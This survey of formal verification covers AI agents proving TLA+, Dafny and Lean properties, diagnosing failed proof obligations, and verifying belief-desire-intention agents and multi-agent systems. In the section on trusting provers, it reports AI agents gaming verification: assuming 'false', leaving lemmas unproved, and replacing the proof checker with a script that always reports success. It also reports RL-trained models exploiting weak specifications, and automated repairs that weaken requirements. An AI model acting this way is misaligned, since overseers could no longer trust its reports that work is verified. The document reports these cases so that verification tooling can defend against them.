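| Model | Solved at maximum effort | Solved at high effort | Solved at low effort | Cost at maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.3% | 34.3% | 35.7% | $329 |
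| GPT-6 Astra | 42.9% | 34.3% | 34.3% | $1,086 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.4% | 0% | 0% | $5,602 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | $31 |

These percentages understate what the agents can do with TLA+ models in general. The full collection has 265 properties, and Cheng and colleagues left most of the others out of the test because AI agents had already proved them. However, 15 of Sol's 31 successes come from a single cache protocol, and Sol proved 16 of the 55 properties in the other 11 models.

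Most failed attempts ended with an incomplete proof, often because the agent had not found a strong enough invariant. For one model of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other programs, Terra wrote about 13,000 lines of intermediate proofs but proved neither of the two properties about leaders. Astra proved them by treating both recorded votes and certain messages still in transit as claims of support for a leader. Astra then only had to check that every action in the protocol preserved those claims.

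Breen and colleagues' system drafts a Dafny program, reads the verifier's errors and tries again, up to 20 times. It solved 56.4% of the LCB-Pro-Dafny problems, whereas GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% with a single attempt. But of its 127 verified programs for easy and medium problems, only 38 passed the original competition's tests. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The specifications did not cover speed, and translating the programs from Dafny to Python slowed some of them.

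Vero counts a project as solved only if the agent proves every specification in it. Agents often failed when a proof depended on invariants shared between modules, because they worked on specifications one at a time instead of building reusable lemmas.

Companies have also used AI to verify existing software. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the machine code of libsignal, which implements the Signal messaging protocol. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Those proofs cover inputs under 64 MB at specified entry points, on a modelled processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash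 Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

### Why the prover need not be trusted

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it. The kernel catches an AI system's errors just as it catches those of a faulty tactic. Chaudhuri and colleagues' agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, but reviewers can concentrate on the specifications and descriptions of the processor's instructions that the result rests on, which total about 26,000 lines.

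The argument works only if the prover cannot change what it has to prove. Kan and colleagues note that an agent with free access to the file can delete or weaken a lemma, and Rocq will still accept the file. Their software therefore also checks that each lemma is present and unaltered. Cheng and colleagues caught agents cheating in three ways:

- One added an assumption equivalent to "false", from which any property follows.
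- Another relied on a lemma whose proof it had left out.
- A third replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success.

Their software now keeps the model and the properties in read-only files, rejects new assumptions, and requires a proof of every lemma the result depends on. It runs the final check in a fresh environment with the original tools.

There is less reason to trust results from TLAPS and Dafny, because they also depend on their solvers. While preparing the benchmark, Cheng and colleagues found that TLAPS expanded one nested definition incorrectly. An AI agent that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever passes could hit such a fault by chance, so important results are worth rechecking with a different tool.

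### What people still have to do

People still have to decide whether the specification describes what they want. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained language models by rewarding them for Dafny programs that passed verification. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. Tan then removed the faulty tasks and let the models make several attempts at each remaining task. On this cleaner set, the success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

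AI systems can also help find errors in specifications. Vero lets agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, or that the reference code is wrong, and these proofs exposed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed. But an agent can't prove that a satisfiable specification is the right one, or that assumptions such as the shop's limit on fees are true.

People also have to decide what to do when an AI system finds a flaw. An agent working on TLAPS-Bench found that a model of MongoDB's database allowed one transaction to read data at different timestamps through two routers. Earlier model checking had missed this because it used only one router. The counterexample alone does not show whether the model or the database needs to change.

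## Finding out why an obligation fails

When a tool fails to discharge an obligation, the fault may lie in the design, the specification, the proof or the tool. The error message is often the same for all four, but each needs a different repair.

| Cause | Example | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| The design is flawed | The purchasing agent reserves no money for fees | Change the design |
| The specification is wrong | "Every paid request is approved" fails when a manager withdraws an approval after payment | Correct the specification |
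| An invariant or contract is too weak | "Spending stays within 100" fails without the invariant about reservations | Strengthen the invariant or contract |
| An assumption is missing | The corridor robot gets home only if people delay it at most m times | State the assumption and look for evidence |
| The prover cannot find the proof | A claim about lists of any length needs induction | Add a lemma, or use a different prover or a proof assistant |

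A function's contract is its precondition and postcondition. A failed obligation is true only when the prover caused the failure. In the other four cases, some state satisfies all the hypotheses but violates the goal, so giving the solver more time can't help.

### An order of investigation

It makes sense to begin with the cheapest checks and suspect the prover last:

1. Read what remains of the goal. The tool has often proved part of it already.
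2. Search for a counterexample with an SMT solver or a model checker.
3. Test whether the system can reach the state in the counterexample. If it can, the design or the specification is wrong, and somebody has to decide which.
4. If it can't, look for the hypothesis that would exclude that state. This is usually a stronger invariant or contract. If only the behaviour of the surroundings excludes the state, the missing hypothesis is an assumption.
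5. If no counterexample turns up, add lemmas or give the solver more time.

AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks*, part of the guide to the SPARK tool GNATprove, recommends a similar order. Users first run the program with its assertions switched on, then look for missing annotations, and only then consider the limits of the provers. For the first step, *How the Analyzer can Help the User Help the Analyzer* (2021) explains that GNATprove tries to report the smallest part of a property it cannot prove, along with a counterexample that users can follow through the code.

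If the property is long, the user can also add assertions at intermediate points to find where the proof fails. For a postcondition "P or Q", for instance, AdaCore suggests asserting P on the paths where P should hold and Q on the others. If the error message reads "reached time limit", giving the provers more time may help. If it reads "gave up", they stopped for some other reason, and a different prover or a lemma is more likely to help.

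Ke, Wu and Li (2026), in *SCHWARZ*, built a system in which an AI agent repairs failed SMT obligations for C and Rust programs. They point out that an agent usually sees only a timeout or "unknown", whether the specification is wrong, a lemma is missing, the solver has too many irrelevant facts, or the formula uses an unsuitable kind of arithmetic. Their system therefore gives the agent the failed obligation itself. If the obligation is H ⊢ Q, the agent can propose a lemma m, and the software checks two things:

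H, m ⊢ Q

H ⊢ m

The first check shows that the lemma is sufficient, and the second shows that it is true. Without the second, the agent could propose Q itself as the lemma.

In one C program, the solver had the algebraic fact it needed but timed out because it also had to work out how C converts and multiplies integers of different sizes. The proof succeeded after the agent added a lemma stating that the machine arithmetic agreed with ordinary arithmetic and did not overflow. Ke and colleagues normally stop the solver after 10 to 20 seconds. A well-stated step often takes milliseconds, so a timeout suggests that the obligation needs reformulating. Their system solved 91.5% of 1,000 C tasks, which averaged 1,427 lines, while the conventional verifier CPAchecker solved 60.1%.

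### Using tests to separate the causes

A counterexample from a prover can be misleading when one function calls another. Suppose function f has to raise x by at least 2, and all it does is call g. The contract of g requires it to raise x by at least 1. Petiot, Kosmatov and colleagues (2018), in *How Testing Helps to Diagnose Proof Failures*, compare two versions:

- If g adds 1, then f is wrong.
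- If g adds 2, then f is right, but the contract of g is too weak to show it.

The prover checks f using only the contract of g, which is the same in both versions, so the proof fails both times. It could return the same counterexample, in which x goes from 0 to 1, for both versions.

Petiot and colleagues separate these cases by running the program. Their tool, StaDy, works in three stages:

1. It turns every annotation into a check and searches for an input that makes the real program fail one. If g adds 1, the input x = 0 does so.
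2. If it finds none, it replaces g with code that may return any result its contract allows, and searches again. A failure now means that the contract is too weak, because the real code did not fail on that input.
3. If both searches cover every path through the program and find nothing, the prover is at fault. If they cannot cover every path, the cause remains unknown.

StaDy treats loops in the same way, with the loop invariant as the contract. For a model made of events, a model checker can run two searches, one from the initial state and one from every state that satisfies the invariant. If only the second search finds a violation, the invariant is probably too weak, although a limited first search may have missed a real fault.

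Sometimes a proof fails because several contracts are too weak in combination, not because of any single one. Suppose f calls three functions and must add at least 4. Each function adds 2, but its contract requires it to add only at least 1. Replacing any one function with its contract still guarantees 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, but replacing all three guarantees only 3. StaDy therefore tests contracts one at a time and then all together. The designer could repair this proof by strengthening any one of the three contracts to require at least 2, since 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

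When a program has too many paths to cover, users can restrict the search to small inputs. In one example, the prover could not discharge an obligation about arrays because somebody had removed a lemma that needs induction. StaDy could not cover arrays of every length, but it found no failure in arrays with fewer than five elements, so it reported that the prover was probably at fault. This is a reasonable guide to what to try next, but a failure could still appear in longer arrays.

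Petiot and colleagues tested the method on 26 correct C programs, making one small change at a time, such as replacing < with ≤ or deleting part of an invariant. This produced 2,036 variants, of which the provers could still verify 462. In 1,347 of the other 1,574, the first search found a real conflict between code and specification. The second search explained another 157, leaving 70 without a diagnosis. Diagnosis took 2.2 seconds on average, less time than the provers' failed attempts.

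Those figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the programs had 35 to 100 lines and a single random change tends to cause a blatant error. The experiment also provides little evidence about the hardest case to diagnose, a true statement that the prover cannot prove. *Your Proof Fails?* (Petiot, Kosmatov and colleagues, 2016), an earlier account of the method, acknowledges that planting errors is probably the wrong way to study it. When StaDy finds a conflict between code and specification, a person still has to decide which to change.

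### Goal decomposition trees

Agents that share an environment make diagnosis harder, because a fault may appear only when they act in a particular order. The goal decomposition tree, a method designed for such systems, splits an agent's main goal into smaller ones. In *Agent Design with Goal Decomposition Trees*, Mermet, Simon and Zanuttini (2008) give every goal a satisfaction condition, a formula that must be true when the agent has achieved the goal. The formula can compare the states before and after, as in x′ > x.

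The agent achieves the goals at the bottom of the tree by single actions. It achieves every other goal through subgoals, which an operator combines. With the operator SeqAnd, for example, the agent must achieve two subgoals in order. The tree then generates proof obligations:

- Whenever the agent starts an action, the action's precondition must hold.
- The action's postcondition must imply the satisfaction condition of its goal.
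- The action must preserve the invariants of the agent and the environment.
- For SeqAnd, the satisfaction conditions of the two subgoals must together imply that of the parent goal.

Each obligation for an operator concerns only one goal and its subgoals, so a designer can change part of the tree without repeating every proof.

Other agents can change shared variables between two subgoals, but not this agent's internal variables. The obligation for SeqAnd therefore leaves out whatever the first subgoal established about shared variables. The SyncSeqAnd operator works like SeqAnd but locks chosen variables so that no other agent can change them between the subgoals.

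### Two failures from one missing lock

Mermet and Simon (2019), in *Using Proof Failures to Help Debugging MAS*, tested whether failed obligations could help a designer find a fault in a multi-agent system (MAS). In their example, a producer turns its own wheat into flour and puts the flour on a shared shelf, which holds at most two pounds. A consumer takes two pounds at a time to make bread.

Let w be the producer's wheat and q the flour on the shelf. The producer may start only if w > 0 and q < 2, and the consumer only if q > 1. The producer's main goal, A, is to use one pound of wheat and add one pound of flour:

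w′ = w − 1 ∧ q′ = q + 1

SeqAnd splits A into goal B, which uses the wheat, and goal C, which adds the flour. The system generated 18 theorems for the proof assistant PVS, which proved 16 automatically. The two failures both concerned the producer. One was the obligation that B and C together achieve A, and the other was the obligation that C preserves the invariants, including q < 3.

The obligations refer to four moments:

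| Moment | Wheat | Flour |
|---|---|---|
| Just before B | w₁ | q₁ |
| Just after B | w₂ = w₁ − 1 | q₂ = q₁ |
| Just before C | w₃ = w₂ | q₃, with nothing to link it to q₂ |
| Just after C | w₄ = w₃ | q₄ = q₃ + 1 |

For the first failure, PVS displayed 15 hypotheses and one remaining goal. The hypotheses about flour that matter here are

q₁ < 2, q₂ = q₁, q₃ < 3, q₄ = q₃ + 1 ⊢ q₃ = q₁

The part of A about wheat no longer appeared, so PVS had proved it. Proving the rest required q₂ = q₃, meaning that the flour does not change between the end of B and the start of C. The equivalent fact about wheat was available because only the producer can change its own wheat.

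The second failure left the goal q₃ + 1 < 3. The hypotheses include q₃ < 3, which is not enough, since q₃ could be 2. If q₂ = q₃ were also known, the goal would follow from q₁ < 2. Both failures therefore come from the missing fact q₂ = q₃, but they expose different bugs. In the first, the producer does not raise the stock by exactly one pound, which is its goal, and in the second, the shelf overflows.

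Mermet and Simon then ran the system with two producers, P1 and P2:

| Step | P1's wheat | P2's wheat | Flour on the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| P1 uses wheat | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| P1 adds flour | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| P1 uses wheat again | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| P2 uses wheat | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| P2 adds flour | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| P1 adds flour | 3 | 4 | **3** |

Both producers started work while there was room for only one more pound. The purchasing agent had a similar fault when two copies of it shared a budget and one acted while the other was halfway through an update.

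A test with one producer could never reveal the overflow. The producer starts only when the shelf holds at most one pound. Nobody else adds flour, and the consumer cannot start until there are two pounds, so the amount stays the same until the producer reaches C. By the same reasoning, the first bug also needs a second producer, although Mermet and Simon attribute it to interference between producer and consumer. The proofs failed anyway because the obligations cover any number of agents. If the real system will have only one producer, the designer could state that as an assumption and keep the original design.

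For the general case, Mermet and colleagues replaced SeqAnd with SyncSeqAnd and locked the flour variable. No other agent could then change the flour while the producer was between B and C, and PVS completed the proof. However, agents that lock variables can end up waiting for each other forever. Their method assumes that this won't happen but doesn't prove it, so the assumption belongs in the list that accompanies the proof.

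The case shows that a failed proof can lead developers to a bug that ordinary testing would easily miss, but it is weak evidence about how often this works. It is a single small example in which Mermet and Simon planted the error themselves and analysed the failures by hand. They also assumed that a failure normally means a mistake in the specification, because their method generates obligations that provers should find easy. With harder obligations, many failures could come from the prover's limitations instead. They hoped eventually to match kinds of failure with likely causes and repairs. *How Variables Graphs May Help to Correct Erroneous MAS Specifications* (Mermet and Simon, 2023) took a step towards this by graphing how the variables in an unproved theorem depend on each other, but it too was a preliminary case study.

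### Event-B Agent

Event-B Agent, the system by Wang and colleagues, automates diagnosis and repair. A language model first divides the written requirements among several levels of refinement, then writes an Event-B model for each level. At each level, the model checker ProB searches for violations within set limits, and the language model corrects any that ProB finds. Automatic provers then try to prove every obligation.

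When an obligation fails, the software compares it with seven categories of failure and suggests repairs. For example, if an expression may have no value, the software suggests changing the guard or invariant that contains the expression. The language model chooses one small operation, such as strengthening a guard, adding an invariant, or substituting a specific value for x in a hypothesis about all x. The software accepts a series of repairs only if the obligation is then proved, and it reruns all the proofs after each change to the model.

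Wang and colleagues compared the system with three others on 27 examples, using GPT-5 throughout. They counted a requirement as fulfilled if it appeared in the model and all its obligations held.

| System | Obligations discharged | Requirements fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with automatic provers | 89.2% | 69.0% |
| Cursor, a general coding agent | 90.1% | 68.9% |
| PAT-Agent, which relies on model checking | 95.6% | 75.8% |
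| Event-B Agent without suggested repairs | 96.5% | 83.5% |
| Event-B Agent | 97.9% | 93.8% |

The suggestions helped, and current language models would probably do better, since this version of GPT-5 dates from August 2025. But the table also shows that the discharge rate means little alone. PAT-Agent's models had 95.6% of their obligations discharged but fulfilled only about three-quarters of the requirements. As Wang and colleagues warn, a model can achieve a high rate by leaving out the difficult requirements. The count of fulfilled requirements also depends on labels that the language model attached to parts of the model it wrote. A label records which requirement a formula is meant to express, but the formula may express it badly.

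They describe three repairs to a model of the search for a function's smallest value. In the model, f is the function, n is the number of values, i is the position the search has reached, and j is the position of the smallest value found so far.

**Making an expression well defined.** The variable has_j records whether the search has found an answer. The original invariant was

has_j = TRUE ⇒ f(j) = min(ran(f))

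where ran(f) is the set of values of f. The obligation failed because j might lie outside dom(f), the positions where f has a value. The agent changed the invariant to

has_j = TRUE ∧ j ∈ dom(f) ⇒ f(j) = min(ran(f))

The operation is called StrengthenInvariant, but this change makes the invariant weaker. If the search ended with a position outside the domain, the new invariant would still be true. The written requirement was that j must be in the domain and f(j) must be the minimum. A faithful repair would put the new condition on the other side:

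has_j = TRUE ⇒ j ∈ dom(f) ∧ f(j) = min(ran(f))

In this model, the event that ends the search chooses a position in the domain, so the weaker invariant caused no problem. But it would not catch a later change that let the event choose a position outside the domain.

**Making a refinement correct.** When there are no values to search (n = 0), the abstract model leaves j unchanged, but the detailed model sets it to 0. The two models agree only if j is already 0. The agent added the invariant n = 0 ⇒ j = 0, which created new obligations for the events, and the provers discharged them all. This repair is the best of the three because the added fact is proved and nothing else becomes weaker.

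**Preserving an invariant.** The search starts with i = 1 and j = 0, and the model expresses this as an invariant:

n > 0 ∧ searching = TRUE ∧ i = 1 ⇒ j = 0

One event skips a value that is no better than the current best and raises i by 1. Its obligation failed for the case where i is 0 beforehand, because i would then become 1 and j could be anything. This case can never arise in the search, since i starts at 1 and only rises. The agent added the guard 1 ≤ i to the event, so i is at least 2 afterwards and the invariant holds trivially.

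This works, but the invariant i ≥ 1 would have been a safer repair, because every event would then have to preserve it. With the guard, if somebody later changed the model so that i could be 0, the event would become unavailable in that state, and no failed obligation would reveal the mistake.

### When a repair weakens the requirement

The quickest way to discharge a failed obligation is often to weaken the specification. In the producer's case, a designer could delete q < 3 from the invariant and remove the flour from the satisfaction condition of A. Both failed obligations could then be proved, but the shelf would still overflow.

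The risk grows when software makes the repairs, because a discharged obligation looks like success. About 57% of the operations that helped Event-B Agent discharge obligations changed the model, alone or together with the proof. Some of its rules suggest adding an axiom when a hypothesis is missing. Event-B doesn't require proof of an axiom, so the missing hypothesis can be assumed without being proved. Rerunning the proofs cannot reveal the problem, because they now rely on the axiom. Ke and colleagues avoid this by requiring a proof of every lemma the agent proposes.

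Each kind of repair needs its own check:

- If an invariant or postcondition has changed, prove that the new version implies the old one. Event-B Agent's second repair passes this test because it only adds an invariant. If the test fails, somebody has to compare the new version with the written requirement.
- If a guard is stronger, prove that the event can still happen whenever the system needs it. The enabledness obligation for refinements does this.
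- If there is a new axiom or precondition, add it to the list of assumptions and find evidence for it, or prove that every caller meets it.

Tools can help find suspicious repairs. Dafny (2023) describes a feature that records which parts of a program each proof relies on and uses this record to report contradictory specifications, redundant assumptions and code that no specification covers. If a proof passes after a repair but no longer depends on the code it is supposed to verify, the repair has probably made the specification vacuous. AI agents sometimes make failing obligations pass in this way.

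Weakening a specification is sometimes right, because the original may have required too much. Suppose step C waited until the shelf had room. The shelf could then never overflow, even without a lock. The first obligation would still fail, because other agents could change the amount of flour between B and C, so the total might not rise by exactly one pound. The designer would have to decide whether the total matters or only that this producer adds one pound. If only the producer's contribution matters, the satisfaction condition was wrong, and changing it is the right repair.

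## Agents programmed with beliefs, goals and plans

For programs built from explicit beliefs, goals and plans, the proof obligations are mostly about what the agent believes, whereas the failed obligations for the flour producer were about actual amounts of wheat and flour.

Most of these programs follow the belief, desire and intention (BDI) model. According to *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), desires are the agent's long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. The model is still in use. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) adopts it partly because engineers can verify a BDI agent's decisions.

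### Why the logic needs belief and goal operators

Ordinary program logic could describe such an agent with plain true-or-false variables, for example u₁ for "the agent believes room 1 is clean" and u₂ for "the agent has the goal that room 1 is clean". Alechina, Dastani and colleagues (2010), in *Using Theorem Proving to Verify Properties of Agent Programs*, point out that this hides the link between the two. It becomes hard to state the general rule that an agent does not pursue what it already believes to be true. With the operators B, "the agent believes", and G, "the agent has the goal", the rule takes one line:

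Bφ ⇒ ¬Gφ

The definitions of B and G have to match what the program computes. If an agent only looks up its beliefs in a list, B must hold only for the beliefs in that list, not for everything that follows from them.

GOAL is an agent language with a logic of this kind, which de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, introduced along with the language. An agent's mental state is a pair (Σ, Γ), where Σ holds its beliefs and Γ its goals. Jensen (2022), in *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents*, defines the operators in the proof assistant Isabelle:

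- Bφ holds if φ follows from Σ.
- Gφ holds if φ follows from a single goal in Γ and does not follow from Σ.

The beliefs must also be consistent, and each goal must be possible and not yet believed achieved.

An agent that has two goals does not necessarily have the goal of achieving both at once. A robot can have the goals of being in the store room and being at its dock, to be achieved at different times, without having the impossible goal of being in both places at once. Jensen (2021), in *Towards Verifying GOAL Agents in Isabelle/HOL*, used Isabelle to check counterexamples to the law that goals combine in this way, and to other laws that seem plausible. ¬Bφ, which means that the agent does not believe φ, is also easily confused with B¬φ, which means that the agent believes φ is false. An agent with no information about φ satisfies only the first.

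### A robot that collects a block

Jensen (2021), in *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent*, applies the logic to a simulated robot that has to deliver a red block. The robot starts in the drop zone, r0, and the block, ba, is in room r1. The robot has to go to r1, move next to the block, pick it up, return to r0 and put it down.

Hoare triples describe the actions, with formulas about the mental state as preconditions and postconditions. An action that is not enabled leaves the mental state unchanged, so in that case the postcondition of a triple must already be true. The user supplies two sorts of triple as axioms. Effect axioms give what an action changes, and frame axioms give what it leaves alone. One frame axiom, for every action a except picking up and putting down, is

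{¬B holding(ba)} a {¬B holding(ba)}

Without frame axioms, nobody could prove that the robot still wants the block after it has moved.

To get from single actions to a result about the whole run, Jensen uses the operator "ensures". The formula φ ensures ψ means that φ stays true until ψ becomes true, and that ψ does become true. It requires two things:

- Every action a satisfies {φ ∧ ¬ψ} a {φ ∨ ψ}, so no action can take the agent off its route.
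- At least one action a satisfies {φ ∧ ¬ψ} a {ψ}, so some action makes progress.

The second triple also shows that the action is enabled, since a disabled action would leave ψ false. The argument assumes fairness, meaning that every action keeps being scheduled. Five "ensures" statements, one for each stage of the robot's trip, combine into a proof that the starting state leads to B collect(red).

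### One obligation from statement to proof

For the first stage, the formulas are

φ₁ = B color(ba, red, r1) ∧ B in(r0) ∧ ¬B holding(ba) ∧ G collect(red)

ψ₁ = B color(ba, red, r1) ∧ B in(r1) ∧ ¬B holding(ba) ∧ G collect(red)

where color(ba, red, r1) means that ba is a red block in r1. The only difference is where the robot believes it is. The action that makes progress is goTo(r1), and its obligation is

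{φ₁ ∧ ¬ψ₁} if enabled(goTo(r1)), do goTo(r1) {ψ₁}

In an appendix, Jensen discharges it by hand:

1. A rule for conditional actions splits the obligation in two. If the action is not enabled, ψ₁ must already hold. If it is enabled, it must make ψ₁ true.
2. For the first part, Jensen argues that φ₁ guarantees that the action is enabled, so the case never arises.
3. For the second part, the invariant that the robot is in only one place at a time lets Jensen add ¬B in(r1) to the precondition and ¬B in(r0) to the postcondition.
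4. A rule for "and" splits the resulting triple into three, each of which is an axiom.

| Before goTo(r1) | After goTo(r1) | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| B in(r0) ∧ ¬B in(r1) | B in(r1) ∧ ¬B in(r0) | Effect axiom |
| ¬B holding(ba) | ¬B holding(ba) | Frame axiom |
| G collect(red) ∧ B color(ba, red, r1) | The same | Frame axiom |

Step 2 has a gap. The condition for goTo(r1) requires the robot to believe that it is not holding the block, B ¬holding(ba), but φ₁ contains only ¬B holding(ba). A robot with no belief either way satisfies φ₁ but cannot move. The condition also fails if the robot believes a red block is in r0, which φ₁ does not rule out. Adding the missing facts to φ₁ would easily fix the gap, but Isabelle would have rejected the step as written.

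The other actions must not disturb the first stage. For example, the robot may go to r0 only if it believes that it is holding a block and is somewhere else. φ₁ rules this out, so the action is disabled. Under another rule, {φ} a {φ} holds if φ implies that a is not enabled. Jensen works through this one case and only sketches the rest of the first stage and the other four stages.

### What Isabelle checked

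Jensen's 2021 work in Isabelle covered mental states but not Hoare triples or "ensures". The 2022 version covers the whole framework in about 2,400 lines and proves all five stages for a simplified robot in another 1,100. This robot has simpler conditions for acting, and neither gap in the handwritten proof arises. Jensen translated the GOAL code into the logic by hand, using annotations in the code to show which action causes which change in the robot's beliefs, and Isabelle has not checked this translation.

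Any statement can be proved from contradictory axioms, so the Isabelle version requires a proof that some way of updating beliefs satisfies all the axioms together. That proof does not show that the axioms are true of the robot's surroundings. In the handwritten version, a frame axiom keeps the belief about the block's location unchanged until the robot puts the block down. The robot therefore still believes the block is in r1 while carrying it on the way back, but this false belief does not affect the proof.

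The final result is also a belief, B collect(red). Concluding that the block really is in the drop zone requires Jensen's assumptions that there is only one agent, that it starts with complete knowledge, and that every action is instantaneous and has a predictable result. A robot in the simulator normally sees a block only when it enters the block's room, so Jensen wrote the location into the robot's initial beliefs.

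The simplified robot has five actions, so five stages require 25 triples, even though only one action is possible in any state. Jensen found such proofs tedious to write by hand. AI systems like the one that reproved the Iris lemmas could probably do most of that work now, but somebody would still have to model the surroundings.

### Two earlier approaches

Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque had already built a richer logic in the proof assistant PVS, described in *The Cognitive Agents Specification Language and Verification Environment for Multiagent Systems* (2002). In their language, CASL, an agent knows φ if φ is true in every situation it considers possible. Agents can inform each other of facts and ask each other to adopt goals. Their example is a meeting scheduler in which organisers send requests to the agents that manage people's diaries.

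The main result they describe is that every program without unbounded loops terminates. The proof uses the length of the remaining program as a variant, since each step shortens it. To complete the proof in PVS, they had to deal with programs that choose a number i and then perform an action i times, which have no loop but also no fixed length. They excluded such programs by requiring every choice to lead to a program of the same structure. The theorem covers the organisers, but termination of the whole scheduler was left for later. A later thesis, Shapiro's *Specifying and verifying multiagent systems using the cognitive agents specification language (CASL)*, specifies three multi-agent systems and proves some of their properties.

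Alechina and colleagues wanted proofs that need no human guidance, so they used a simpler language and an automatic prover. Their example is a vacuum cleaner with two rooms to clean and a battery that lasts for one room. It has one rule for cleaning each room and one for recharging. They write vac³ for three rule applications in a row, and prove two statements about a cleaner that starts in room 1 with a charged battery:

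- ⟨vac³⟩(B clean1 ∧ B clean2): some run ends with the agent believing both rooms are clean.
- [vac³](B clean1 ∧ B clean2): every run ends that way.

The second statement would be vacuously true if the program could not run at all, but the first rules that out. The prover took almost no time over the first statement, but Alechina and colleagues had written the prover's input by hand. Generating the input automatically would require 64 frame axioms for each action, one for every combination of the agent's possible beliefs and goals. Alechina and colleagues acknowledge that this more or less turns the proof into model checking.

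### Robots that take over from failed ones

When several agents work together, some may fail before they finish their work. *Development of Fault Tolerant MAS with Cooperative Error Recovery by Refinement* (Pereverzeva, Troubitsyna and Laibinis, 2012) uses Event-B to design a group of cleaning robots in which the survivors must still reach the goal. The territory is divided into zones, and each zone into sectors. Base stations assign sectors to robots, and both stations and robots can fail.

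The first model has one variable, which records whether the territory is clean. Refinements then divide the goal of cleaning the territory into goals for zones, and those into goals for sectors. Gluing invariants state that the territory is clean exactly when every zone is clean, and that a zone is clean exactly when every sector in it is clean. Later refinements add robots, base stations, messages, failures and recovery rules. If a station fails, another takes over its zones and robots. If a station has no working robots left, it receives some from another station.

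To show that the work comes to an end, Pereverzeva and colleagues use the variant

number of uncleaned sectors + number of robots attached to a station

A completed task lowers the first number, and a failed task lowers the second because the station drops the failed robot and can give the sector to another. With ten dirty sectors and three robots, there can be at most 13 attempts. As with the purchasing agent's orders, a falling variant does not show that the next attempt ever happens. That requires a further proof that some robot can always act while a sector is dirty, and the paper does not report one.

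The result also depends on at least one robot and one station surviving. The model expresses this as a guard under which a robot can fail only if more than one is active. The guard is an assumption, like the limit on the corridor robot's delays. Pereverzeva and colleagues say that it usually holds for large groups and planned to test it with probabilities. They also assume that stations detect every failed robot and that no message gets lost.

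Unlike the GOAL proof, this model includes the territory as well as what the agents know about it. Each station keeps a map, and an invariant requires every working station's map to show all dirty sectors as dirty. An out-of-date map may still show a clean sector as dirty. The model has more than 230 proof obligations, and automatic provers discharged about 80% of them. The proofs hold for any number of robots, zones and sectors. Pereverzeva and colleagues report that the work uncovered missing requirements, but do not list them.

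### Model checking the agent program

The usual alternative is to check the program directly. The MCAPL framework does this for several BDI languages with Agent JPF, the model checker that Webster and colleagues used for their unmanned aircraft. Louise Dennis describes the framework in a keynote paper also called *Verifying autonomous systems*. In the paper's simplest example, a robot has one plan to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and another to follow a path if it believes there is a path. The two possible beliefs give four cases. If the plans have the wrong priority, the robot drives on when it detects both a path and an obstacle. Dennis says that errors like this, which appear when several things happen at once, are typical of what the method finds.

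A cruise control with four yes-or-no perceptions can already receive 16 combinations each time it acts. To reduce the number, Dennis and colleagues assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once:

| Perceptions allowed | States explored | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Any combination | 4,906 | 32 min 17 s |
| Only those that fit the assumptions | 1,677 | 8 min 22 s |

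A monitor can check the same assumptions while the car is running. To test this, the researchers removed the feature that stopped the driver from accelerating unsafely. The changed program failed the check when any combination was allowed, but passed under the assumptions. When the driver accelerated unsafely in a motorway simulation, the monitor reported that an assumption had failed.

| | Proof in an agent logic or Event-B | Model checking the program |
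|---|---|---|
| Handles | A model, which can have any number of agents if the logic allows it | The code that the agent will run, with a fixed set of perceptions |
| Cost grows with | The number of actions and stages, and the difficulty of finding invariants | The number of combinations, which doubles with each yes-or-no perception |
| Returns on failure | An unproved goal, which may or may not reveal a bug | A run that violates the property in the modelled surroundings |

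People who favour model checking value being able to verify the program directly, without translating it. The search is also automatic and happens before deployment, so it does not slow the agent down. Shapiro and colleagues chose proof because they thought model checking restricted what a specification could express. Pereverzeva and colleagues chose it because they did not want to limit the number of agents, and Alechina and colleagues because they knew of no model checker for their logic. Jensen sees an important advantage in having Isabelle's kernel check every step.

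*On using Theorem Proving for Cognitive Agent-oriented Programming* (Jensen, Hindriks and Villadsen, 2021) acknowledges that work on agent logics has remained mostly theoretical. Jensen also concedes that proofs about small agents like the block collector use no quantifiers and resemble model checking in many ways, so there is little reason to prefer proof for such agents.

Large systems may need both. Dennis describes a rescue rover in which one agent chooses where to search, another carries out the plan, and a separate planner finds routes. Researchers verified the agents with the model checker Agent JPF and the planner's algorithm with Event-B, then used first-order logic to combine the guarantees. The first agent's contract requires it to choose the location with the strongest heat signal, whatever the locations are. Agent JPF verified this only for locations written into the test environment,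 so the combined proof assumes more about that agent than Agent JPF verified.

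## Robots and vehicles

The model of the corridor robot treats movement as one-metre jumps and leaves out the motion in between. A real robot keeps moving while its software decides what to do. If it checks for obstacles ten times a second, it can have room to stop at one check and be too close to stop by the next. Proof obligations for robots and vehicles therefore have to cover the motion between decisions as well as the decisions.

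### Hybrid programs

A hybrid program describes software and physics together. It looks like an ordinary program, but it can also contain differential equations, which give the rates at which quantities such as position and speed change. Differential dynamic logic is a logic for proving statements about hybrid programs. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, builds the programs from six constructs:

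| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := e | Set x to the value of e |
| ?Q | Continue only if Q is true |
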